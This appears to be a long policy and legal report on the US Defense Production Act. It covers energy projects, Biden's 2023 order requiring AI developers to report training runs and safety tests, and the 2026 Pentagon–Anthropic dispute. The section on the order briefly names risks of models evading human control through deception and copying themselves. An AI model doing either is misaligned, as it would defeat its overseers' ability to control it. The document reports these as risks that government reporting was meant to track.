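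It is too early to judge most of the results. The power line project is supposed to add about 290 megawatts of capacity over two years. The pipeline has been stalled for years, and New York officials oppose it, so $42 million may not be enough to get it built.

The coal power plants are to receive more than eight times the $50 million limit in section 303. Trump could waive that limit because he had declared a national emergency over energy in January 2025. The administration could also argue that the $1 billion appropriation counts as approval to exceed it, or that the plants address several shortfalls, each with its own limit.

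Some of the projects fit the definition better than others. A coal plant is covered because it produces energy. According to Rodas, environmental groups objected that coal is dirty and expensive, but that is a policy objection and doesn't affect whether the definition covers the plant. The Oakland terminal fits less clearly, because its purpose is to ship coal to countries such as Japan and South Korea. The administration argues that exports support American mines and reduce allies' dependence on other suppliers. That argument requires treating an export terminal as part of energy production or as a "directly related activity".

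A different weakness of the refinery plan is that one of its aims, cheaper gasoline, is normal for a government but does not appear in the definition of national defense. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) promises families lower fuel prices as well as stronger national security, though experts doubted that the plan would lower prices, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. Trump did address defense in October, when he formally determined that shortfalls in energy production put it at risk, according to Jeyaretnam's *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (2026).

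### The dispute over scope

Grabow argues that the Act has become a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention", and the last few years support him. Biden found that solar panels were essential to national defense, Trump called that an abuse, and a year later Trump made similar findings for fossil fuels. The war with Iran had changed the country's military needs somewhat, but the two presidents' energy policies explain the reversal much better.

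The latest announcements also suggest that defense was not the only consideration. Roll Call describes three, all made within about three weeks of the November midterm elections. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican in a close race, appeared at the pipeline announcement, and a Virginia Republican with a serious challenger attended the one for the power lines. Vice President JD Vance announced a refinery expansion in Texas while campaigning there for the party's Senate candidate. None of this proves that the projects lack merit.

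Bell also complains that the wider scope has weakened the Act as a tool for preparing for war. There is less evidence for this. The Defense Department made 208 of the government's 222 Title III investments between 2018 and 2024, although some of the 208 were for pandemic supplies. The department also kept placing rated orders routinely. Congress paid for much of the pandemic and energy work with separate appropriations, so that work probably took little money from weapons, though it may have taken officials' time. The Hudson Institute reports that the Pentagon's office for the Act is short of staff and expertise, but that could happen under a narrow definition of national defense too.

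Defenders of the broad reading point out that modern armed forces depend on civilian industry. Military bases use the public power grid, and weapons contain commercial chips. Congress made the same argument when it wrote in the Act's findings that military production is "deeply and directly influenced by" the competitiveness of the whole economy. Jeb Nadaner, an official in the first Trump administration, told the Hudson Institute that the Act can fill supply gaps that would otherwise stop production of crucial military systems, and mobilize the country in a crisis such as COVID-19.

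This argument is correct, but it has no obvious limit. Defense also depends on farms to feed soldiers and on housing for factory workers. If dependence alone made something part of "national defense," the definition would exclude almost nothing, and Congress would have had no reason to keep adding categories to it.

Defenders also argue that Congress approved each expansion. This is true of the definition, because no president could have added disasters or critical infrastructure alone, and Congress has had dozens of renewals in which to remove them. It is less true of individual uses. Congress endorsed Nixon's reading of the Act only after he had acted on it, but it approved the pandemic response almost immediately, with money and specific waivers. In 2025 it provided $1 billion without naming any products, which left the president to decide what counted as defense.

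Congress authorized the broad categories, including all kinds of energy. Presidents concluded that heat pumps, a coal terminal and a pipeline were each essential enough to qualify. Section 303 sets no test for what is "essential."

Agencies have stretched the Act's methods as well as the subjects it covers. Officials have read Title III's general language about developing production to allow grants, which have largely replaced the loans, guarantees and purchases that the title names. Between 2018 and 2024 the government made one direct loan under the Act and guaranteed none. A snapshot of fiscal 2025 in the Hudson Institute's report shows 28 grants and no use of any other Title III incentive. Grants give the government less protection if a project fails, because a borrower has to repay a loan and the government pays on a purchase commitment only if the company delivers the goods.

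## What did the 2023 order make AI developers report?

On October 30, 2023, Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence. In section 4.2(a), he used the Defense Production Act to direct the Secretary of Commerce to make companies building the largest AI models report on their training runs, their security and their safety tests. The owners of very large computing clusters also had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were. Commerce collected the information with an industrial base survey under section 705 of the Act.

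The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies. It was addressed to the Secretary, so a company had no duty to report until Commerce asked it to.

### Who had to report, and on what

The order (Federal Register, 2023) covered companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop potential dual-use foundation models". A foundation model is a large AI model that people can adapt to many tasks. To count as dual-use, a model needed at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Safeguards did not exempt a model, since a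 user might get around them.

Companies had to report on three subjects:

- **Training:** any current or planned work to train or develop such a model, and how the company protected that work from "sophisticated threats".
- **Model weights:** who owned and held them, and how the company protected them. The weights are the model's parameters, so anyone who copies them can run the model.
- **Safety tests:** the results of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model fail or misbehave, and what the company had done in response.

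The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, was to write guidance for the tests. Until it did, companies had to report any test results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

Section 4.2(a) did not require companies to run these tests, so a company that tested little had little to report. It also set no safety standard for models and did not let Commerce delay or block a release. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, suggested a stronger requirement in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024). He said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies needed to "meet that bar".

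The duty to report clusters was broader, covering any company, individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster, even those with no plans to train a model. This let Commerce learn who was able to train a very large model as well as who intended to.

### The compute thresholds

The order let Commerce decide which models and clusters were large enough to report, and it set interim thresholds that applied until Commerce did so. The threshold for models was based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A company can estimate this before training starts, but can only measure a model's dangerous abilities once the model exists.

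The threshold for most models was 10^26 operations. Engineers usually estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word in the training data. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 34 trillion tokens, would therefore need:

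6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.4 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26 operations

This model is just over the threshold. If its developer had stopped training at 33 trillion tokens, the total would have been 9.9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold, and the model would probably have had almost identical abilities.

The threshold for computing clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in a single data center whose machines were linked at more than 100 gigabits per second. At full speed, a cluster at this threshold would perform 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days. Training runs rarely get close to full speed, and at 40 percent of it, the same number of operations would take about 29 days.

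A smaller cluster could train the same model by running for longer. A cluster with a tenth of the threshold speed would take about 116 days at full capacity, so a developer might have had to report a model but not the cluster that trained it.

The order did not specify how to calculate a cluster's maximum speed, and the method greatly affects how many chips it takes to reach the threshold. The Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip when Biden signed the order, performs about 10^15 operations per second in a common 16-bit number format. At that rate, a cluster would need about 100,000 chips to reach the threshold of 10^20 operations per second. Using 8-bit numbers doubles the chip's speed, and so does counting sparsity, a technique that skips some calculations involving zeros. With both, about 25,000 chips would be enough.

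The order set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. A computing cluster just large enough to require reporting could perform that many operations in less than 17 minutes. The order does not explain the lower threshold, but biological models are usually much smaller than general ones, and a model trained on genetic data could be dangerous at a smaller size. It is unclear whether developers had to report the smallest of these models. Training a model with five billion parameters could take more than 10^23 operations, but the order defined a dual-use foundation model as having at least tens of billions of parameters.

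### The survey of January 2024

On January 26, 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which mainly runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop these models. Biden had signed the order 88 days earlier.

On the same day, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said companies would have to tell the government "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety data. Her description was broader than the order, which covered only models above the thresholds. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) listed the reporting requirement among the tasks agencies had completed.

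The public knows very little about what the companies reported. Commerce had received initial responses from major AI developers and computing providers by September 2024, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's note *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. Stanford HAI, a university AI institute that ran a public tracker of the order, was more cautious than the White House and marked the requirement as "in progress". It noted that Commerce had not said which companies had to comply, and it had found no further conclusive evidence by the end of May 2024.

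The replies probably contained few test results for models above the general threshold, because few such models, if any, existed. In September 2024 the bureau wrote that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Companies could still have described their plans, security measures and clusters, and they may have included tests of smaller models. Any test results would have been hard to compare. Boak reported that the companies had agreed on categories of tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard.

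Commerce does not appear to have published the number of replies, the names of the companies or any general findings. This is partly because Section 705 forbids the government to publish confidential survey answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defense. But Commerce has published overall findings from surveys of other industries, so it could probably have released a summary of this one. Without a summary, outsiders cannot tell whether the survey revealed a danger or changed any government decision.

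### The proposed rule of September 2024

The January survey collected information once, but Biden's order called for reports "on an ongoing basis". On September 9, 2024, the bureau released a proposed rule that would have required regular reports, as Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) explains.

The proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024), required companies to notify the bureau every quarter of any training run or cluster that met the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. If a company planned to start training the 500-billion-parameter model in September, for example, it would have followed these steps:

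1. By April 15, the company emails the bureau a notice of its plans through October 15.
2. The bureau sends detailed questions, and the company has 30 days to answer.
3. If the answers are incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct them. It has seven days to answer any follow-up questions, though it can ask for more time.
4. The company sends further notices by July 15, October 15 and January 15, for as long as it has activities to report.
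5. After that, it confirms each quarter that it has nothing to report. It can stop after seven such quarters in a row.

A single training run could therefore lead to almost two years of further filings, though most of these would be short.

The questions had to cover the three subjects in Biden's order and a fourth: any "other information" about the models' safety and reliability, or about activities or risks that raised national security concerns. The bureau listed this fourth subject as a requirement of section 4.2(a)(i), but it does not appear there. The addition would have let the bureau ask about almost any safety problem at a company.

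The bureau also proposed changes to the thresholds, which the Federal Register (2024) sets out:

| | Biden's order | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations to train the model | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, without sparsity |
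| Cluster network | More than 100 gigabits per second | More than 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster location | A single data center | No such condition |

Requiring a faster network and excluding sparsity would have exempted some clusters. Dropping the single-site condition would have brought in others, because machines in several buildings could count as one cluster if their connections were fast enough.

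The proposed wording clarified that, for models, a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If each pair counted as one, the example model would have needed only 5.1 × 10^25 operations, about half the threshold. But the wording was less clear about whether to add up operations across stages of training. It applied the threshold to a "training run", defined as any process by which a model learns from data. Developers usually train a model in stages, first on a huge body of text and then on narrower material that shapes its behavior. If each stage was a separate run, a model could pass 10^26 operations in total without any one run doing so.

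The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It expected the number to grow as AI developed, although Commerce could raise the thresholds to limit that growth.

Like the order, the proposed rule required only reports and set no safety standard for models. The Bureau of Industry and Security still called the information vital, in its announcement, to ensuring that models met "stringent standards for safety and reliability".

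### What the commenters wanted

Business groups objected mainly to how often developers would have to report. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for annual reporting in *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024). In *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, accepted annual or half-yearly reports and asked for 60 days to answer questions.

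Both groups thought the bureau had underestimated the work. It had predicted a total of 5,000 hours a year for all companies, or about 333 hours each if 15 companies reported. With fewer companies the average would be higher, so 333 hours is a minimum and not, as the Chamber called it, a maximum. The groups may well be right that the estimate was too low, because engineers, security staff and lawyers would all have to work on a report. Even so, ten times the estimate would be less than the work of two full-time employees per company. A training run of 10^26 operations would probably have cost around $100 million in computing alone, so the cost of reporting is a weak objection.

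CCIA's concern about security was more serious. The reports would have put the plans and security measures of the country's leading AI developers, and the locations of their clusters, in one government office, an obvious target for foreign spies. The bureau wanted companies to email their quarterly notices and had not yet said how to submit the more detailed answers. CCIA asked it to provide a safer channel, collect no more data than it needed and explain how it would protect the data. Both groups also wanted an explicit exemption from public records requests, although the bureau had already promised to keep the information confidential under section 705.

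Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to using computing thresholds at all. Compute is an imperfect measure of danger, because better training methods can make a smaller model as capable as an older, larger one, and a fixed threshold would miss the smaller model. But the bureau wanted notice of models before companies had trained them, and compute is one of the few things a company can measure that early. A threshold is also easier to defend for a reporting requirement than for a ban, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses it only has to file some paperwork.

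AI safety groups wanted the government to ask for more. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for* (Chaudhry, 2024), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, argued that the quarterly reports should describe companies' testing and safety practices more fully. The institute also proposed a registry to track large collections of chips and a confidential way for employees to report concerns. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, suggested in *Response to DOC Proposed AI Reporting* that officials interview employees and that companies forecast when they or others would develop models with particular dangerous abilities. It also wanted a summary that non-experts could read.

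Talking to employees would have addressed a weakness of the proposal, which relied heavily on what companies said about themselves. The bureau could ask follow-up questions, but the proposal did not provide for inspections or independent tests. The forecasts would have been less reliable than test results, but they could have given the government earlier warning.

### Revocation and what remained

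Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The order had lasted less than 15 months. The bureau had not finalized the rule, so the quarterly reports never became mandatory. The bureau mentioned only one round of reporting in its proposal, the January 2024 survey, which seems to be the only one that took place.

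Commerce still listed the proposed rule under "Final Rule Stage" in a regulatory agenda released in September 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). This was probably an oversight, since the administration showed no other sign of wanting to finish the rule. A 2026 summary of Commerce's agenda, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, does not include the rule, even in its list of withdrawn rules. However, the summary covers only rules that affect international trade, so it does not show whether Commerce formally withdrew the proposal.

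The government imposed the reporting duty quickly because Congress had already passed section 705, Obama's 2012 order had delegated its powers to Commerce, and the bureau already had regulations for running surveys. It did not need a new law, a declared emergency or a period of public comment.

Another part of Biden's order shows how much difference this made. Section 4.2(c) told Commerce to make cloud computing companies report when foreign customers trained large models. It relied on a national emergency over cyberattacks that Obama had declared in 2015, and it required new regulations. The requirements for cloud companies and AI developers both had 90-day deadlines. By the end of January 2024, Commerce had sent AI developers a mandatory survey but had only proposed the rule for cloud companies.

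The faster route left the duty dependent on a president who wanted it. A final rule would have been somewhat harder to remove, since an agency usually has to go through another rulemaking to repeal one. But Congress can overturn a recent rule by simple majority in both houses if the president agrees, and Republicans controlled both in January 2025. The bureau could also have left the rule in place and stopped sending questions, leaving companies with little more to send than a quarterly email.

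The revocation did not change the Act, Obama's delegation or the bureau's general survey regulations. Commerce could therefore send AI developers another mandatory survey without a new order from the president, as long as section 705 is in force at the time. The Trump administration has so far preferred a voluntary approach, which it set out in Executive Order 14409 in 2026.

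## Did the Act authorize the AI reporting requirement?

The Act probably authorized the survey that Commerce sent to AI developers in January 2024. The legal basis for the quarterly reports it proposed that September was weaker, mainly because the proposal put almost no limit on what officials could ask. No court ruled on either one.

### What section 705 allows

Section 705 allows the president to obtain information from "any person", "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He can require reports, make companies keep records, inspect their premises and take sworn testimony. The U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* requires the information to be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to the enforcement or the administration of" the Act.

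When President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, he objected to using this power in peacetime to collect data on American industry. He said this would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans", according to *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a memo by Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) for the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. Congress resolved this in 2003 by adding a sentence confirming that the president can collect information to study "the capabilities of the United States industrial base to support the national defense".

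Under the Act, an inquiry can begin only after a competent official has defined its scope and purpose and the government has made sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data.

A person who willfully refuses to answer can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. If the government has issued a subpoena, a court can also order the person to comply and punish a refusal as contempt. If a company requests confidentiality, its answers become confidential, and an official who willfully leaks them faces the same maximum penalty as someone who refuses to answer.

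It is unclear whether Commerce could start a survey after the Act expired. Section 705 gives the president this power for two more years, but the sunset clause does not list section 705 among its exceptions.

### Earlier surveys

Commerce had assessed the American AI industry under its survey program once before, in 1994. Bullock and colleagues also cite a 2018 study of suppliers for the C-17, an Air Force transport plane, and a 2022 study of supply chains for information and communications technology. Commerce explained in the Federal Register that most of its surveys cover employment, finances, production, research and suppliers, and that some include a few questions specific to the industry.

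The 2011 survey of telecommunications companies is probably the closest precedent for the questions about security. It arose from fears of espionage and had little to do with how much those companies could produce. The C-17 study is useful precedent too, since it included more than ten pages on what suppliers spent on physical security and cybersecurity.

### Commerce's argument

The bureau explained its reasoning in the proposed rule of September 2024. It went roughly as follows:

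1. The Act lets the president collect information on whether American industry can support the national defense.
2. Makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software already use AI, and the largest models could improve their products much further.
3. The government therefore needs to know who is building these models, so that it can decide whether to support their development.
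4. The armed forces cannot rely on a model that behaves unpredictably or that an enemy can disable, so the government also needs to know about testing and security.
5. Enemies and terrorists might use the same models to develop weapons, so the government needs to know which dangerous abilities developers have found and prepare the defense industry for them.

The first premise comes directly from the statute. The second was partly a forecast, and it has held up well. By February 2026 the Pentagon wanted one company's model so much that it threatened to use Title I.

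The third premise connects the reports to the rest of the Act. If officials learned that too few companies were building a kind of model the military needed, they could use Title III to pay for more. The locations and sizes of computing clusters fit this argument especially well, because they resemble the factory data Commerce has always collected.

The fifth premise is the weakest. A test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon measures a threat to the country and is only indirectly connected to what industry can supply. Commerce answered that the results might show a need to invest in countermeasures. The Act's findings give this some support, because they describe an industrial base that must also respond to "natural or man-caused disasters, or acts of terrorism".

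### The first objections: no emergency and no production

Senator Mike Rounds told reporters that "there's not a national emergency" on AI, according to Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024). Nancy Mace, a Republican from South Carolina, made a similar argument that March when she chaired the House Oversight Committee hearing *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). She said the country was not at war and AI was not going away, so the new powers had "no logical sunset", and she called this use of the Act "quite frankly, illegal".

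The legal part of this objection fails because section 705 does not require an emergency. Mace's point about the lack of an end date is a better argument about policy, although Congress chose to make the power available in peacetime.

Other critics argued that the Act is for increasing production. In February 2024 Sean Reyes, then the Utah Attorney General, led 20 states in a letter to Commerce. They argued that the Act lets the president order materials for military defense but not supervise the development of a technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Mace's hearing that Biden had flipped the Act "on its head". Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, praised the order's policies in his opening statement but did not respond to the legal argument.

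The states described the Act too narrowly. Its definition of national defense now covers much more than military materials, and section 705 has always let the government collect information. Biden's order also did not restrict production, since a company that filed its reports could train and release any model it liked. The states' objection would have been much stronger if Commerce had tried to delay a release because of what a report contained.

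An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, made a more careful version of this argument. It described Title VII as a "potpourri" of provisions that help officials administer the Act, and argued that using it to govern frontier AI conflicted with that marginal role. The description is fair, since Section 705 exists to support the Act's other powers. The government therefore has to explain how each question it asks would help it use those powers.

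### Can a survey go on forever?

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group, objected in October that developers would face "ongoing and indefinite reporting requirements". Bullock and colleagues found the other main objections legally dubious but agreed that the ongoing reporting was unusual. Earlier surveys had recorded the state of an industry at one point in time.

The wording of section 705 favors the government. A power to require "such reports and the keeping of such records" seems to cover more than a single questionnaire, and Congress allowed the president to use it "by regulation". Bullock (2024) also argues in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* that nothing in the Act as a whole prohibits a continuous survey. A court might still treat seventy years without a permanent reporting duty of this kind as a sign that Congress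 had not meant to allow one.

The requirement to define an inquiry's scope in advance was a bigger problem for the proposed rule. Bullock points out that the bureau's questions had to address certain topics but "may not be limited to" them. If the questions could change every quarter, it is hard to see how an official could have defined the whole program's scope beforehand. Commerce could have reduced this risk by defining the scope of each round separately or by dropping the open-ended category.

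None of this applies to the one-time survey of January 2024.

### Are safety tests facts about industry?

Mehra (2025) argues against the order in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center. She accepts that section 705 is broad but stresses that Congress tied it to administering the Act, whose purpose is to secure goods and services for national defense. She argues that AI is not in short supply and that the reports seemed more useful for writing future regulations than for obtaining anything the military needed.

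Mehra thinks courts should require a clear connection, or "nexus", between a president's order and the purpose of the statute behind it. She takes this test from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a 1996 appeals court case about an order Bill Clinton issued under a federal purchasing law. Like the Defense Production Act, that law gave the president broad discretion. The case supports her less than it first appears to, because the court struck down Clinton's order for conflicting with federal labor law.

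Most of the AI survey would probably pass even Mehra's test. Bullock and colleagues argue that safety testing is as much a part of advanced manufacturing as molding or machining parts. This seems right for tests of reliability. The Pentagon would not count a factory as useful capacity if its missiles did not work, and it would want to know if an enemy could steal the designs. The tests on biological weapons are harder to justify this way, for the reason given above.

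Mehra also quotes passages from the order about fraud, discrimination and lost jobs, which have little to do with defense. But these come from the order's general statements of purpose and policy. In section 4.2(a), which created the reporting duty, Biden was concerned with weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade human control.

She would allow a narrower order. She thinks President Trump could probably make AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to protect the country against foreign adversaries. She also suggests requiring developers to evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses. That would go further than Biden's order, which did not require any tests. She therefore seems to object as much to Biden's reasons as to mandatory reporting.

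### Companies with no defense contracts

A developer that had never sold anything to the military would have difficulty arguing that section 705 did not apply because it was not part of the defense industry. The section covers "any person", and the 2003 sentence refers to the whole "United States industrial base". The Act defines the domestic industrial base to include companies that could reasonably be expected to meet defense needs as well as those that already do.

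This rule also makes sense for a law about mobilization. Before General Motors made ventilators in 2020, the government would have learned little about the country's capacity to make them by surveying only ventilator companies. The argument is even weaker for today's leading AI developers, because several of them had agreed to supply the Pentagon by February 2026, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

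### Major questions

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it can decide a matter of great economic or political importance. Broad or vague wording is not enough. The Supreme Court gave the doctrine its name in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, when it ruled against a plan to limit greenhouse gases from power plants. The Court has also blocked an eviction moratorium, a vaccination-or-testing rule for large workplaces, and Biden's cancellation of student debt.

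The Court has not defined what makes a question major. *Is Mobilization a Major Question?* (Ward, 2025), by a Pentagon official who works on the industrial base, looks to the costs in past cases for guidance. The debt program would have cost between $469 billion and $519 billion, which the Court noted was about ten times the figure in the eviction case. Ward infers that a program costing $50 billion might be large enough, but admits that a dollar threshold is an oversimplification.

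By that measure, the reporting requirement was tiny. Commerce estimated that it would take 5,000 hours a year, which would cost $2.5 million at $500 an hour. Even ten times that would be 0.05 percent of $50 billion.

Mehra argues that the real cost could be much higher if reporting delayed new products. This is possible, but the rule did not require a company to wait for approval. Her argument about political importance is stronger, since state legislators introduced 694 AI bills in 2024. A court could conclude that Congress should decide how to regulate such a contested technology.

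Even then, a court would have to decide whether Congress had clearly authorized the requirement, and section 705 clearly authorizes mandatory reports. The doctrine would be a much greater threat if Commerce had tried to license AI models, because section 705 does not mention licenses.

The Supreme Court's tariff ruling of February 2026 supports the same conclusion. The Court held 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not authorize Trump's emergency tariffs. That law lets the president "regulate" imports during an emergency but does not mention tariffs. Rozenshtein describes the ruling as a use of the major questions doctrine, though only three of the six justices in the majority relied on it. The other three used ordinary statutory interpretation.

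The ruling does weaken one argument for the government. Mehra had suggested that courts would defer more to a president who based an AI order on foreign threats, as the Supreme Court did when it upheld Trump's travel ban in 2018. But Trump lost the tariff case even though he had also cited foreign threats.

### The end of deference to agencies

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the forty-year-old practice of *Chevron* deference, in which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Federal courts had cited *Chevron* in more than 18,000 cases by 2014, so its loss affects many agencies. *BIS Meets Loper Bright* (Moloney 2025) examines how the ruling affects the same Commerce bureau, which also relies on the broad term "national security" when it restricts trade with foreign parties.

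After the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, a judge would have to decide independently what "industrial base" means and whether it includes AI developers. Commerce might have won that argument more easily before the decision. But the Court also recognized that Congress can choose to give officials discretion. The phrase "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" does this explicitly, so a judge would mainly have to decide where that discretion ends.

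Ward expects the two doctrines together to encourage more lawsuits over the Act. Courts have ruled on it so rarely that neither companies nor officials can be sure of its limits. He worries most that litigation could delay a wartime mobilization. Delaying a survey would do much less damage, although a court could still stop Commerce from collecting answers during the case.

### Free speech

Requiring companies to report test results does not restrict what their models may say, and the First Amendment objection in the states' letter was mostly to a different part of Biden's order. Fox News reported that the attorneys general feared the National Institute of Standards and Technology would use its work on AI to push a "partisan agenda of censorship", including by making developers show that their models could deal with disinformation.

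The AI reporting requirement forces companies to give the government information, which can violate the First Amendment. In September 2024 a federal appeals court found that part of a California law probably violated it by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court thought this forced them to express views on controversial subjects.

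Most of the AI survey's subjects were more factual, covering technical questions such as whether a model can find software vulnerabilities and how a company protects its weights. Courts usually give the government more freedom to require factual information, and companies already file many confidential reports, including tax returns. The riskiest category was probably a model's ability to "influence real or virtual events". If Commerce had used it to ask what a company considered political manipulation, the survey would have been more like California's law.

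Developers may also have free speech rights in how they train their models. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, but Rozenshtein notes that several justices questioned how far this protection extends. These rights matter much more when the government orders a company to change a model than when it asks the company to describe one.

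### Why no court decided

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation sued in January 2024, but only under the Freedom of Information Act. It wanted records explaining why the administration had used emergency powers for AI, and did not ask a judge to decide whether section 705 allowed the survey.

Bullock thought that a challenge to the proposed rule would probably have to come from one of the leading AI companies, since they would have to report. None seemed interested in bringing one. In its comments, Anthropic asked for reports twice a year instead of quarterly, more time to answer and better protection for the data. OpenAI wanted Commerce to ask only for standardized information relevant to national security, and to use it only to ensure that safe and reliable AI remained available. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents many companies that might have objected, complained about the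 paperwork but not about the legal basis.

The companies had already promised to share similar information voluntarily, and the government was a potential customer, so they had little to gain from suing. The lack of a lawsuit is therefore weak evidence that the requirement was lawful, because a company may comply with a doubtful rule if compliance is easy. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, had predicted in 2021 that using section 705 on private AI companies would meet with "challenge and controversy", although he considered the authority strong. The requirement soon became controversial, but Trump revoked Biden's order before anyone challenged it in court.

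## Can the Act force an AI company to drop its usage limits?

Under Title I, the government can make an AI company serve the military ahead of its other customers. It might also be able to set aside usage limits in the company's contract, but it probably cannot make the company retrain its model. No court has ruled on any of this. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. He instead used other laws to exclude the company from defense work.

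### Anthropic's two limits

U.S. defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example. But the policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

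That fall the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. In January 2026 Hegseth directed the department to include "any lawful use" language in all its AI contracts within 180 days.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A contract that allowed every lawful use would therefore allow such surveillance.

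His argument about weapons was mainly technical. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, but thought current models were too unreliable to control them. He had offered to work with the department to make them more reliable, and said it had not accepted the offer.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argued that the government should decide how to fight, within the limits of existing law, and that a supplier should not have a veto. It also said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. On this view, the dispute was about who had the authority to set limits.

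Officials also had practical worries. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to its usage limits. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. In his memo recommending action against the company, he argued that AI models are opaque and that a hostile supplier could alter one to suit its own views.

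Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, defended this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he objected to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be sure what they can do with the technology.

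The point about real-time permission is a good one, because an officer planning an operation cannot rely on a tool if its use might depend on a phone call to Anthropic. The fear of interference is less convincing. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see, change or shut down a model once the department had installed it, and the government stopped arguing that the company could. Amodei had also assured the department that Anthropic did not object to the operation in question.

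If the Pentagon had no plans for either use, as it said, the limits would have had little effect on it in the short run. But accepting one supplier's limits would have made it hard to refuse another's. Anthropic also had to think about the future, because the Pentagon's stated plans would not bind a later secretary.

### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

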